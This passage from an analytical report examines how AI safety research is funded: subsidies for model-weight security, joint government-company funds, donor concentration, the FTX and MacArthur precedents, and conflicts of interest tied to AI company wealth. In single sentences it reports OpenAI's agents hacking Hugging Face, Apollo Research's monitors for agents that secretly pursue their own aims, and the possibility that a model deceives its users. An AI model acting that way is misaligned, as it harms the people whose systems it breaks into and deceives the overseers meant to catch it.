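A company has good reasons to protect a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but it might not pay for the last and most expensive layer of protection. Suppose a company would lose $5 billion in profits if a foreign state stole its best model, and everyone else would suffer $50 billion of harm, for example from cyberattacks using the stolen copy. Suppose also that moving to level 5 would cost $2 billion a year and cut the annual chance of theft from 20 to 5 per cent.

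The company would gain $750 million a year (15 per cent of $5 billion), so it would refuse to pay $2 billion. The public would gain $7.5 billion a year, so the protection would be well worth having. A subsidy of just over $1.25 billion a year would make the move profitable for the company, so a government wouldn't need to pay the full cost. The subsidy would still be more than 100 times CAISI's 2026 budget and about two-thirds of what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

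The public's gain also depends on what other companies do. If a rival with an equally good model stays at level 3, the foreign state can steal the rival's model instead, and the subsidy achieves very little. The company that pays for level 5 would also have less money for research than its rivals. A rule requiring the same security of every leading developer would address both problems within one country, at less cost to taxpayers. The protection is also worth less if anyone can soon download an equally capable model.

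A higher cost could change the answer. Jeffrey guessed that level 5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget. Anthropic now spends almost $40 billion a year on compute alone, so a third of its budget would be more than $13 billion, well above the combined gain of $8.25 billion to the company and the public in the example. But his guess dates from when AI companies were much smaller, and the cost of guards, buildings and background checks probably doesn't grow in proportion to a company's compute. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate, which anyone asking a government to pay would need.

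#### Who pays now

AI companies pay for most of their own security. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time employees in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. Jeffrey guessed at the time that most leading companies were between security levels 2 and 3. Gekker and colleagues think companies could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two or three years with their own money. They expect level 5 to take at least five years and to require help from national security agencies.

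Private companies can't buy some of that help. They can't run counterintelligence operations or give their staff government security clearances, and they don't know all the methods foreign spies use. Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments could also share the cost of secure data centres, test the companies' defences or promise to buy from developers that reach a certain level of security. These are mostly proposals, although the US Energy Department's laboratories already work with AI companies on scientific research and have experience of guarding nuclear secrets.

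Three of the paper's authors could profit from the public money they argue for, because they work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI companies and governments. They disclose this connection, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether it had affected the recommendations. Two of the three also contributed to the draft standard, so the paper and the standard are not independent evidence that level 5 needs government help.

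Public money would not guarantee success either. Chinese hackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and using them to reach better-protected ones. They also took 22 million personnel records from the US government. AI companies depend on long chains of suppliers too, so a well-guarded data centre might not be enough to protect them.

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit that wrote the draft standard, is doing some of the planning. It brings together about 100 technical experts from AI companies, governments and data-centre firms. It wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. If the work takes five years from now, that target is too early. Jeffrey cited a five-year estimate from RAND in 2024, so either the field has made little progress since then or nobody has updated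 the estimate.

Chips and buildings take years to design, so somebody has to pay before the need is obvious. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, suggests that US agencies move 5 to 10 per cent of their AI research money into security and reliability. Based on non-defence spending in fiscal 2025, this would provide $165 million to $330 million a year. That could pay for a lot of research, but probably not for several secure data centres.

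Kraprayoon, who also worked on the expert survey, proposes advance market commitments for some of the rest. The government would promise to buy a product, such as a secure system for training large models, if someone develops one that meets a set standard. Suppliers would know that a customer was waiting, and taxpayers would pay nothing if every attempt failed. But suppliers would have to fund the research themselves, and the government would need a reliable way to test whether a system could keep out another state's best hackers.

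## Funds that combine public and private money

Governments, companies and donors can also pool their money in a fund that chooses projects through a single process. Such a fund can offer researchers access to a company's computing power and the standing that comes with government backing. It can also give companies influence over research on their own products.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to support alignment research outside government. The project began with over £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's AI safety institute, ARIA, Anthropic and several donors, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits. In February 2026 OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, and Microsoft,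 Australia's AI safety institute and more donors joined, bringing the total to £27 million.

OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no amounts for the other members, so it doesn't show how much came from taxpayers. Some of the money stayed in the country it came from. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the Canadian research organisation CIFAR committed C$1 million, which went to four Canadian projects at C$165,000 each for the first year.

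The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, and 60 projects in eight countries won grants. Many winners came from outside computer science. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, one team of economists is studying whether making AI systems forget things could help people control them. A Stanford team is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

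About 7 per cent of all applications to the Alignment Project succeeded, compared with 59 per cent of those shortlisted. Most applicants were therefore rejected in the first stage, when the AI Security Institute's own researchers read short outlines. The timetable in the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gave them eight days to do this. Applicants rejected at this stage received no individual feedback.

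Each shortlisted team then had about three weeks to improve its proposal with help from one of the institute's researchers. That researcher could not judge the final version, which a separate panel assessed before a selection board made the decision. Proposals had to meet standards for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability to do the work. Some funders could also add their own scoring, so a company or donor could influence which projects its money supported.

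One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the project's advisory board. The selection board is separate, and the rules required the institute to consider conflicts of interest. LawZero may well have deserved the grant, but the decision would be easier to trust if the project published how it handled this case.

The rules on results vary with the source of the money. Researchers own what they invent, but the project receives a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. The coalition decides any limits on publication case by case, and the institute told applicants to check their funder's requirements before sharing results. For-profit companies could receive venture capital in return for shares, and investors may want to keep commercially valuable findings private.

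In February 2026, the government promised a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme as "unlikely" in 2026 without giving a reason, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The institute's chief scientist and several alignment researchers have left for Resolution. Their departure may have contributed, because the fund, despite its many backers, relied on a small team of the institute's researchers to draw up the shortlist and advise applicants.

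### Four other joint funds

Open Philanthropy helped to fund the National Science Foundation (NSF)'s $20 million programme on safe machine-learning systems. Under the NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the agency ran the peer review and chose the winners. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read proposals, anonymous reviews and later project reports, but they had no vote. Their employees could not take part in any proposal.

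The programme's first awards went to 11 projects, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*. Only two of the project descriptions focus on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Others deal with self-driving cars, robots and power systems. These can be good safety projects, but a donor mainly worried about frontier models might have chosen different ones. The NSF has since archived the call for proposals.

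The AI Safety Fund combines company and philanthropic money, and none of its listed funders is a government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in 2023 with Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The fund has $12 million, according to the *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the leading AI companies support. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second.

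The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. The *RFP* (2024), a call for cybersecurity proposals, promised that criticism of the fund's funders would not disqualify an applicant. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum, whose board consists of executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, awarded the second round in November 2025, ten months after the deadline for cybersecurity proposals.

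That change does not prove that the companies influenced any award. The winners include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, work that could embarrass a developer. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limited the first grants to research on models that companies had already deployed. Researchers could not use the money to study a more capable model that a company was using only internally.

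The Common Good Cyber Fund gives governments a larger role, though it isn't an AI safety fund. It supports non-profits that maintain internet security or protect people such as journalists from hackers. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, contributes money alongside Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the governments of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. The society's foundation handles the grants with advice from a committee.

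In its pilot, the fund invited a small group of organisations to apply and gave six of them a total of $1.9 million. The Internet Society discloses that one of the six, the Global Cyber Alliance, received $300,000, partly to chair the advisory committee. It is reasonable to pay a coordinator, but awkward when the coordinator also receives money for its own programmes. The fund opened its 2026 call to all eligible non-profits, offering at least $3.5 million over two years. It hopes eventually to spend $50 million a year, according to Help Net Security's *Common Good Cyber Fund launches to support nonprofits protecting the internet*.

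In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that studies how AI systems interact, announced a fund of up to $10 million with support from Google's charitable arm. The fund supports research on how large groups of AI agents built by different organisations behave, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Agents that are safe on their own could, for example, cause a sudden burst of trading when they react to one another.

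Schmidt Sciences runs the application process, but all the funders consider the proposals, and each can attach its own conditions to the awards it pays for. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* includes a useful requirement that applicants show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem anyway. But three papers, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, inspired the call, so the funders shaped its questions before anyone applied.

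| Fund | Who controls selection | What funders may see or restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Institute researchers make the shortlist; a selection board decides | Publication terms depend on the funder |
| NSF programme | NSF | Donors see proposals, anonymous reviews and reports, but have no vote |
| AI Safety Fund | Meridian at first, then the companies' forum | Calls favour open results unless openness could cause harm |
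| Common Good Cyber Fund | Internet Society Foundation, with an advisory committee | Mostly pays for services, so research results matter less |
| Multi-agent fund | The funders jointly | Each funder can add conditions; researchers normally keep their inventions |

### Whether public money attracts private money

A government's contribution to a joint fund might persuade others to give more, or it might lead donors to take their money elsewhere because the government is already paying. Economists have studied both effects in other fields.

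*Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D*, a 2009 paper by Margaret Blume-Kohout, Krishna Kumar and Neeraj Sood, estimates that an extra federal dollar for life-science research at an American university brought in 33 cents from other sources. Good universities attract money from many sources, so simply comparing universities would exaggerate the effect of federal grants. The researchers instead tracked each university over time and tried to isolate changes in federal funding that did not result from changes in the university itself. The increase was larger at lower-ranked universities, perhaps because other funders took a federal grant as a sign of quality.

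Non-profits may account for little of that increase. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, a 2016 study of many academic fields by Lauren Lanahan, Alexandra Graddy-Reed and Maryann Feldman, found that a 1 per cent rise in federal funding went with a 0.41 per cent rise in non-profit funding and a 0.47 per cent rise in industry funding. That is only about 4 cents of non-profit money for each extra federal dollar, because the federal government gave universities roughly ten times as much research money as non-profits did.

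The US Department of Energy ranks small companies that apply for research grants. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compares those just above the funding line with those just below it. This design is particularly convincing because the companies should have been similar apart from the grant. An early grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 per cent to 19 per cent. Howell thinks this happened because the money paid for prototypes, which showed investors that an idea could work. Later grants of about $1 million had no such effect.

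Larger companies also seem to respond to public research. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used changes in defence spending to estimate the effect of government-funded research, because those changes often depend on wars and politics rather than on an industry's prospects. They found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research in an industry led to about 5 per cent more privately funded research.

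The evidence from charities is less encouraging. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne followed more than 8,000 American charities in their 2011 paper *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* A government grant reduced private donations by about 75 per cent of its value, mainly because the recipients cut back on fundraising. A safety non-profit that won a public grant might similarly stop looking for new donors. A joint fund could reduce this problem by paying part of a project's cost and asking the non-profit to raise the rest.

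Extra money can also raise researchers' pay without producing much more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee argued that ignoring this effect makes public research spending look 30 to 50 per cent more effective than it is. Suppose a field employs 1,000 researchers at $200,000 each, and a new fund adds $20 million a year. At the old salary, that would pay for 100 more people. If competition for staff raises everyone's salary by 4 per cent, $8 million goes to people already in the field, and the rest pays for only about 58 more.

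This last problem is probably serious in AI safety because the field is short of experienced researchers. The Alignment Project may have partly avoided it by supporting economists, mathematicians and physicists who were not already working on alignment. Training would help more, but the project's rules barred grants from paying for it.

The results on attracting private money are harder to apply to AI safety. Universities and energy companies have many possible funders, but Coefficient Giving alone provides more than half of AI safety philanthropy, and the average response of hundreds of donors is a poor guide to what one organisation will do. If Britain paid for a project that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have supported, Coefficient Giving could move its money to another safety project. The public grant would then crowd out private money from the first project without reducing the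 total for the field.

Howell's result is probably most relevant to safety start-ups, since they can attract investors if an early test succeeds. It is less relevant to theoretical alignment, which may never produce anything to sell. The studies measure how private funders respond to governments, not whether a donor who funds research first makes a government more or less likely to pay for it later.

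The £12 million that joined the Alignment Project after its launch is only weak evidence that public funding attracts additional private money. Some of it came from another government, and several of the private members already supported safety research. OpenAI might have spent its £5.6 million on outside researchers anyway, or on its own safety team. The fund increased total safety spending only if its members would otherwise have spent some of the money on something other than safety.

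### Company money and independent research

A good argument for letting AI companies pay into a joint fund is that they then share the cost of research that all of them can use, which reduces the spillover problem. Taxpayers also pay less for research that makes the companies' products safer.

So far, however, these five funds have promised or planned only about $83 million in total, including the Common Good Cyber Fund's pilot. Not all of the $83 million is for AI safety, and it is roughly half the size of Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution.

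Access to models could be more valuable than money, since only the companies can provide their unreleased systems. But the Alignment Project mainly offers grantees computing power and credits for using models over the internet, which don't give them access to the inner workings of the companies' models or let them test those models before release. The AI Safety Fund covered only deployed models. Companies that joined these funds have therefore given researchers less access than they could.

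A government can make a joint fund more credible, especially to academics who would hesitate to take money directly from an AI company. The companies also gain credibility from the government. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, a very small sum for a company of its size, and this earned it a place in a ministerial announcement about safe AI. The credibility companies gain does not make the research worse, but officials should be careful not to treat a contribution as evidence that a company's own models are safe.

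Government money also comes with the government's aims. When it launched the Alignment Project, the UK government argued that solving alignment would remove a barrier to AI adoption and help keep Britain competitive. Researchers can pursue many useful questions within those aims, but a project that might conclude that Britain should adopt AI more slowly would fit them less well, even though the fund accepts non-technical proposals.

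The conflict of interest is most serious when companies help to fund tests of their own products. A finding that a company's newest model deceives its users might hurt that company's sales, while work on a general theory of alignment is unlikely to hurt any one company's. The AI Safety Fund pays for a lot of testing, so losing its independent administrator matters more than it would for a fund that supports theory.

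Companies can influence researchers without a formal veto. The Alignment Project usually pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their progress, and Schmidt Sciences normally pays for long projects one year at a time. These arrangements protect funders from wasting money on a failing project, but they also give researchers a reason to avoid upsetting whoever decides on the next payment. A company could reduce that pressure by paying its full contribution in advance to an independent administrator and giving up any say over awards or publication.

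The NSF programme comes closest to this arrangement, and its choice of projects shows that a funder may have to give up some control over the research questions. A company that wants answers to a particular question could pay for that research separately, under its own name. When the research tests the company's products, it is reasonable for the company to accept less control over the questions in exchange for results that outsiders can believe.

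## The risks of depending on a few donors and on AI wealth

One couple provides more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety research and can stop without anyone's permission. Much of the new donor wealth comes from the companies that researchers study, so a fall in share prices could wipe out money that donors meant to give.

### When one donor sets the limits

In January 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that more than half of AI safety philanthropy came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Many organisations got about 80 per cent of their budget from the foundation. Based on Manifund's more recent figures, the field would lose $300 million if Coefficient Giving, the couple's adviser, cut its expected 2026 giving by 30 per cent. That is more than Manifund expects any other funder to give.

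Good Ventures had already withdrawn from several areas when Todd made his estimate. He listed many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, groups associated with the rationalist community, such as MIRI and LessWrong, and many think tanks outside the United States, which worried about appearing influenced by an American funder. Good Ventures still had plenty of money, but Moskovitz explained that controversial grants also took up limited time and attention.

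Other donors have filled part of the gap. SFF recommended $1.6 million for MIRI in 2025, and MIRI then held its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million. Longview and Macroscopic support work on digital minds. But replacing a dominant donor is hard. If an organisation with a $5 million budget loses a funder that provided 80 per cent of it, the other donors have to increase their giving from $1 million to $5 million to keep it the same size.

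A dominant funder can also shape research without withdrawing funding. Campos and Schiff write that Open Philanthropy's money let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" throughout the field. Researchers who know what the main funder believes may propose projects that fit those beliefs, even if nobody asks them to.

Coefficient Giving agrees that the field needs more funders. In its 2025 appeal, it said that others could "correct our blind spots" and make bets it would not make itself. It claims that new donors' grants could be two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. If that is right, $10 million from a new donor would do as much good as another $20 million to $50 million from Good Ventures, which gives a rough estimate of how much the field loses by having its funding so concentrated. In July 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said he did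 not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" as AI wealth grows, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

But more donors won't necessarily bring more independent judgement. Coefficient Giving already advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions to give, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Ten donors who follow the same advice will mostly fund the same projects. Donors add more variety if they hire their own staff or use a different adviser.

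The safety lab FAR.AI is an example of mixed funding. It secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, enough to double its team of 15 researchers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters and argues that varied funding helps the lab stay independent and survive changes in what funders want.

Some of the five supporters are financially linked. Coefficient Giving is one of them, and it has funded another, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Jaan Tallinn's money has gone into two of the others, SFF and the AI Safety Fund. Some contributions are also small. The $919,000 that SFF recommended for FAR.AI in 2025 was about 3 per cent of $30 million. How well protected a lab is therefore depends on how much it would lose if its largest donor left, as well as on how many donors it has.

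Governments can dominate a field in the same way. CAISI depends on Congress for almost all its money, and officials can change which subjects they favour, as NIST did with its research agreements in 2025. But a president usually needs Congress's help to make a deep cut. When the administration asked to cut the NSF's budget by more than half, committees in both chambers proposed far more money than it had requested. No legislature can overrule Good Ventures, though a researcher it rejects can try another donor. A researcher rejected by a national science agency may have no other public funder at home.

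### How quickly money can disappear

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, an exchange where customers traded and stored cryptocurrency. By September the fund had committed about $160 million to work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term concerns.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, after customers rushed to withdraw their money and it could not pay them. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would not be able to honour many of its grants. Some people had already left jobs or started organisations because of the grant money. Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

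The collapse also hurt projects that FTX had never funded. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its programmes on long-term risks, because far more projects now needed its help. Some FTX grantees had to return money, because American bankruptcy law allows an insolvent company's administrators to recover some earlier payments for creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to pay back $26.8 million, as much as it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

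An exact repeat of FTX's collapse is unlikely. FTX misused its customers' deposits, while the largest new donors' wealth is in real companies, one of which now has to publish audited accounts. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have also learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. A lab that spends $10 million a year and keeps $15 million in the bank has 18 months to replace a donor, but it would be in trouble within weeks if it had no reserve and had hired staff on the strength of promised donations.

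An honest and solvent donor can also stop funding a field. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, directed $231 million to reducing nuclear dangers between 2014 and 2020, and in some years provided more than half of all foundation grants in the field, according to Politico. In 2021 it announced that it would end this funding. An evaluation it had commissioned found no clear route to the foundation's main goal for weapons-usable nuclear material. MacArthur was still winding down its programme when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and made nuclear threats.

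MacArthur gave its grantees about two years' notice and final grants, which is much better than FTX's grantees got, but other foundations did not replace all the money. MacArthur had a sensible reason to leave, which makes the precedent worrying for AI safety. A funder that wants measurable progress may give up on preventing a disaster, since the best result is that nothing happens. Donors to AI safety will face the same temptation if several years pass without a catastrophe.

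Governments can also withdraw funding. In 2025 the NSF cancelled more than 1,000 grants it had already awarded. In August 2024, a month after winning an election, Britain's Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. It revived the Edinburgh project the following year with £750 million.

Government cuts can be far larger than any a donor could make. The president's proposed reduction in the NSF's budget is more than twice what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026. But researchers have more ways to fight a government's decision. For example, a federal judge ordered the administration to restore grants to University of California researchers. FTX's grantees could only join the other creditors or look for new funders.

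### What followed Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Much of that wealth may eventually go to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three pools of shares with different rules. The table values each pool at the 23 November closing price of $87.64 per share.

| Pool | Approximate value | When the money could move |
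|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching shares | $70bn | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledges of 80 per cent of their shares | $118bn | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The founders' pledges are the least certain. Anthropic told investors that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder could legally withdraw one. The founders have not decided when to give or to whom. Employees' money may also be slow to reach research, because many will put their shares in donor-advised funds, which have no minimum annual payout.

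These values can change quickly. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 two trading days later. The Public Benefit Fund alone lost about $8 billion on paper, more than four times what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026. On the second of those two days, the technology-heavy Nasdaq rose by about 6 per cent while Anthropic's shares fell. Someone whose wealth is in one company can therefore lose money even when the market rises.

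None of the three pools is reserved for AI safety. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), safety research will mostly stay inside the company, because it has commercial as well as public value. The main example of the fund's work is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The company's largest charitable pool might therefore give independent safety researchers very little. Anthropic's employees could be a more important source of funding for them, since many have ties to effective altruism and choose their own causes.

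In the best-known forecast, which also covers all causes, Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes this figure as a modelled projection that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so an extra $40 billion would be an increase of about 6 per cent. Nobody knows what share of the extra money will go to AI safety, but one-twentieth would give the field $2 billion a year, slightly more than donors expect to give in 2026.

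Past fortunes are a reason for caution about how much AI wealth will be given away. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to act with more urgency, because they believe the technology brings both great danger and great promise. Even donors who want to move fast will need people to assess projects, and the field is short of grantmakers.

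### Donors who own what researchers study

The OpenAI Foundation has an unusually direct conflict of interest. Its OpenAI shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If a safety study reduced the value of those holdings by 1 per cent, the loss would be almost $1.7 billion, nearly seven times what Manifund estimates the foundation will give to AI safety in 2026.

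The foundation may still fund critical research. It has a charitable mission, and it can also appoint OpenAI's board, according to Bradley Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026). If it funded a study that found a serious danger, it would have the power to act on the result, unlike an ordinary donor. So far there is little evidence of whether it will fund such research. The foundation gave only about $41 million to all causes in 2025, but the restructuring that gave it these holdings came only that October. It has since approved $1 billion in grants in eight months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report.

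Anthropic's founders would have a conflict of interest even after keeping their giving pledges. Together they control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder decisions. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that a founder can give away 98 per cent of their shares and still help decide how those votes are cast. Giving away shares reduces a founder's financial interest in Anthropic's success, but they would still have a career and a reputation to protect.

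Coefficient Giving also has ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who built its AI programme, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Moskovitz was an early investor. A spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The money available for their charitable work may still depend on Anthropic's value.

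Donors with such ties may favour research on how to make AI safe, on the assumption that companies will keep building more powerful systems. They probably won't order researchers to hide results, but research on whether the companies should stop could get much less money. Suppose donors spend $95 million on making new systems safer and $5 million on how countries could halt their development. After a few years there will be far more evidence about the first approach, and officials may take this as a sign that it is better.

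Tallinn is the best counterexample. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, yet SFF has used his money to support MIRI, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. It helps that the evaluators who recommend SFF's grants don't have to share his views. Donors could reduce the problem further by selling their AI shares, or by giving the money to an independent body that chooses the grants.

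Governments also have financial interests in AI. The US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and many governments hope AI will bring growth and tax revenue. A finance minister might therefore dislike a study that calls for slower development as much as an investor would. But a government's financial interest is generally weaker than an investor's, because a government has many other sources of income and has to pay for the damage when something goes wrong.

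### When share prices pay for scrutiny

OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate after its agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving supports. If Redwood depended on fees from AI companies, it could lose future work by writing a harsh report. Donations help protect it from that pressure. But Coefficient Giving has ties to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, which could lead OpenAI's supporters to question Redwood's findings.

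Stan also sees a danger that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative" of their valuations. Donors who own AI shares can give more to groups like Redwood when the shares rise, but they have less to give when the shares fall, and the groups may then have to cut staff. Giving has followed share prices before. In 2022, Open Philanthropy reduced its planned grants to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help the world's poor, from $500 million to $350 million, partly because a fall in the stock market had shrunk its assets.

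Having several donors protects a lab less if their wealth rises and falls together. Suppose a lab receives $4 million from each of five donors, three of whom hold most of their wealth in AI shares. If a crash leads those three to halve their giving, the lab loses $6 million at once, or 30 per cent of its budget.

How much this matters depends on why prices fall. If AI turns out to be less capable than investors hoped, the world may need less safety research, so a smaller budget does limited harm. If prices fall because an AI system has caused a disaster, more investigators will be needed while their funding shrinks. If prices fall because interest rates rise, there will be less money to study models that are as dangerous as before.

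There is also an argument for holding AI shares. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), the economist Brigitte Roth Tran showed that a charity can sometimes do more good by investing in companies whose activities it opposes. The investment pays best when those companies are growing and doing the most harm, which is when the charity most needs money. Similarly, an AI safety donor's shares would rise as companies race to build more powerful systems. The argument works in a boom, but not after a disaster that lowers share prices.

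A donor can keep some of that advantage and still protect researchers by selling enough shares to fund the next few years of grants, putting the proceeds in government bonds, and keeping the rest invested. In Redwood's case, $70 million in bonds would cover the two years of funding that Coefficient Giving recommended, whatever happened to Anthropic's share price. Paying the whole grant in advance would protect researchers even better, although the donor would lose some power to stop a failing project.

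Public budgets depend much less on the value of AI shares. Congress did not base CAISI's $10 million limit on Anthropic's valuation, and a stock-market crash would not automatically change it. Government investigations, however, are more exposed to politics. The administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in the middle of an investigation, for reasons unrelated to the board's finances.

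### Reich's case against foundations, and for them

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who later advised the US AI Safety Institute, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that a large foundation turns private wealth into public power with very little accountability. A foundation that makes bad grants doesn't lose customers or votes. Grantees who see the mistakes have good reason to keep quiet if they want another grant. Reich also objects that foundations can last forever, so a donor's wishes can bind people born long afterwards. That objection is weaker for Tuna and Moskovitz, who intend to give their money away within their lifetimes.

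Taxpayers help to pay for this private power, and may cover more than half the cost of a grant without having any say in it. Suppose a founder of an American company gives a charity $100 of listed shares that originally cost almost nothing. If the founder had sold the shares instead, they would have owed up to $23.80 in federal taxes. The gift also reduces the founder's income tax by up to $35. The government therefore loses as much as $58.80 in revenue, and the founder gives up as little as $41.20. The subsidy for a very large gift can be much smaller, because the law limits how much a donor can deduct in a year.

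Reich would keep foundations because he thinks they can serve democracy by testing unusual ideas over long periods, even decades. If an idea works, voters and officials can decide whether the government should take it over. Andrew Carnegie similarly paid for library buildings on condition that each town agreed to fund the running costs, so local people had to decide whether they wanted a library.

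Early AI safety research fits this defence fairly well, because national AI institutes later took up some of the work that donors had paid for. The defence is less convincing for a funder that gives away $1 billion a year, because a programme of that size can shape the field before anyone else has judged the results. The defence also depends on the public being able to learn from the experiments, which is much harder when donors publish their successes but not their failures.

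Lester Salamon, who studied how governments and non-profits work together, described the weaknesses of charity more systematically in a 1987 paper. He called them "voluntary failure", as a counterpart to the market failures that economists use to justify government action. He identified four weaknesses:

- **Insufficiency:** donations don't reliably match what is needed, and they can fall in bad times. AI safety's dependence on share prices is an example.
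- **Particularism:** donors favour the people and causes they know. Most of the field's money comes from the United States and Britain, and researchers elsewhere may find it harder to get.
- **Paternalism:** the people with the money decide what everyone else needs. The public has had almost no part in choosing which AI risks donors study.
- **Amateurism:** well-meaning people do work that needs trained professionals. This is probably the weakest charge today, since donors now fund many leading researchers.

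Salamon thought governments were better than non-profits at raising money reliably, through taxes, and at setting priorities democratically and making services available to everyone. Non-profits could respond faster and adapt their work to particular people. He therefore saw public funding for non-profits as a good way to combine the strengths of both, not as a sign that either had failed.

Voters have less control over research than this suggests, because an election covers taxes, schools, wars and much else. A citizen who dislikes one $20 million research programme can hardly use a vote to end it. Openness may matter more in practice. Americans can request records from a federal agency, and auditors can examine its spending. Neither is true of a private foundation, but it must list its grants in a public tax return each year. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a company, so it doesn't have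 to file such a return. Anthropic has promised to publish more about how it will govern the fund.

Journalists could provide some of the missing scrutiny, but donors are funding some of their work too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, plans to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). The money could pay for investigations that newsrooms can't afford. It might also make newsrooms slower to investigate the movement's donors, unless they disclose the grants and keep funders out of editorial decisions.

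### The political attack on AI safety donors

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has been the most prominent critic of these donors. He used Nirit Weiss-Blatt's work to accuse them of manufacturing public distrust of AI. In October 2025 he also accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture" strategy of spreading fear to win rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

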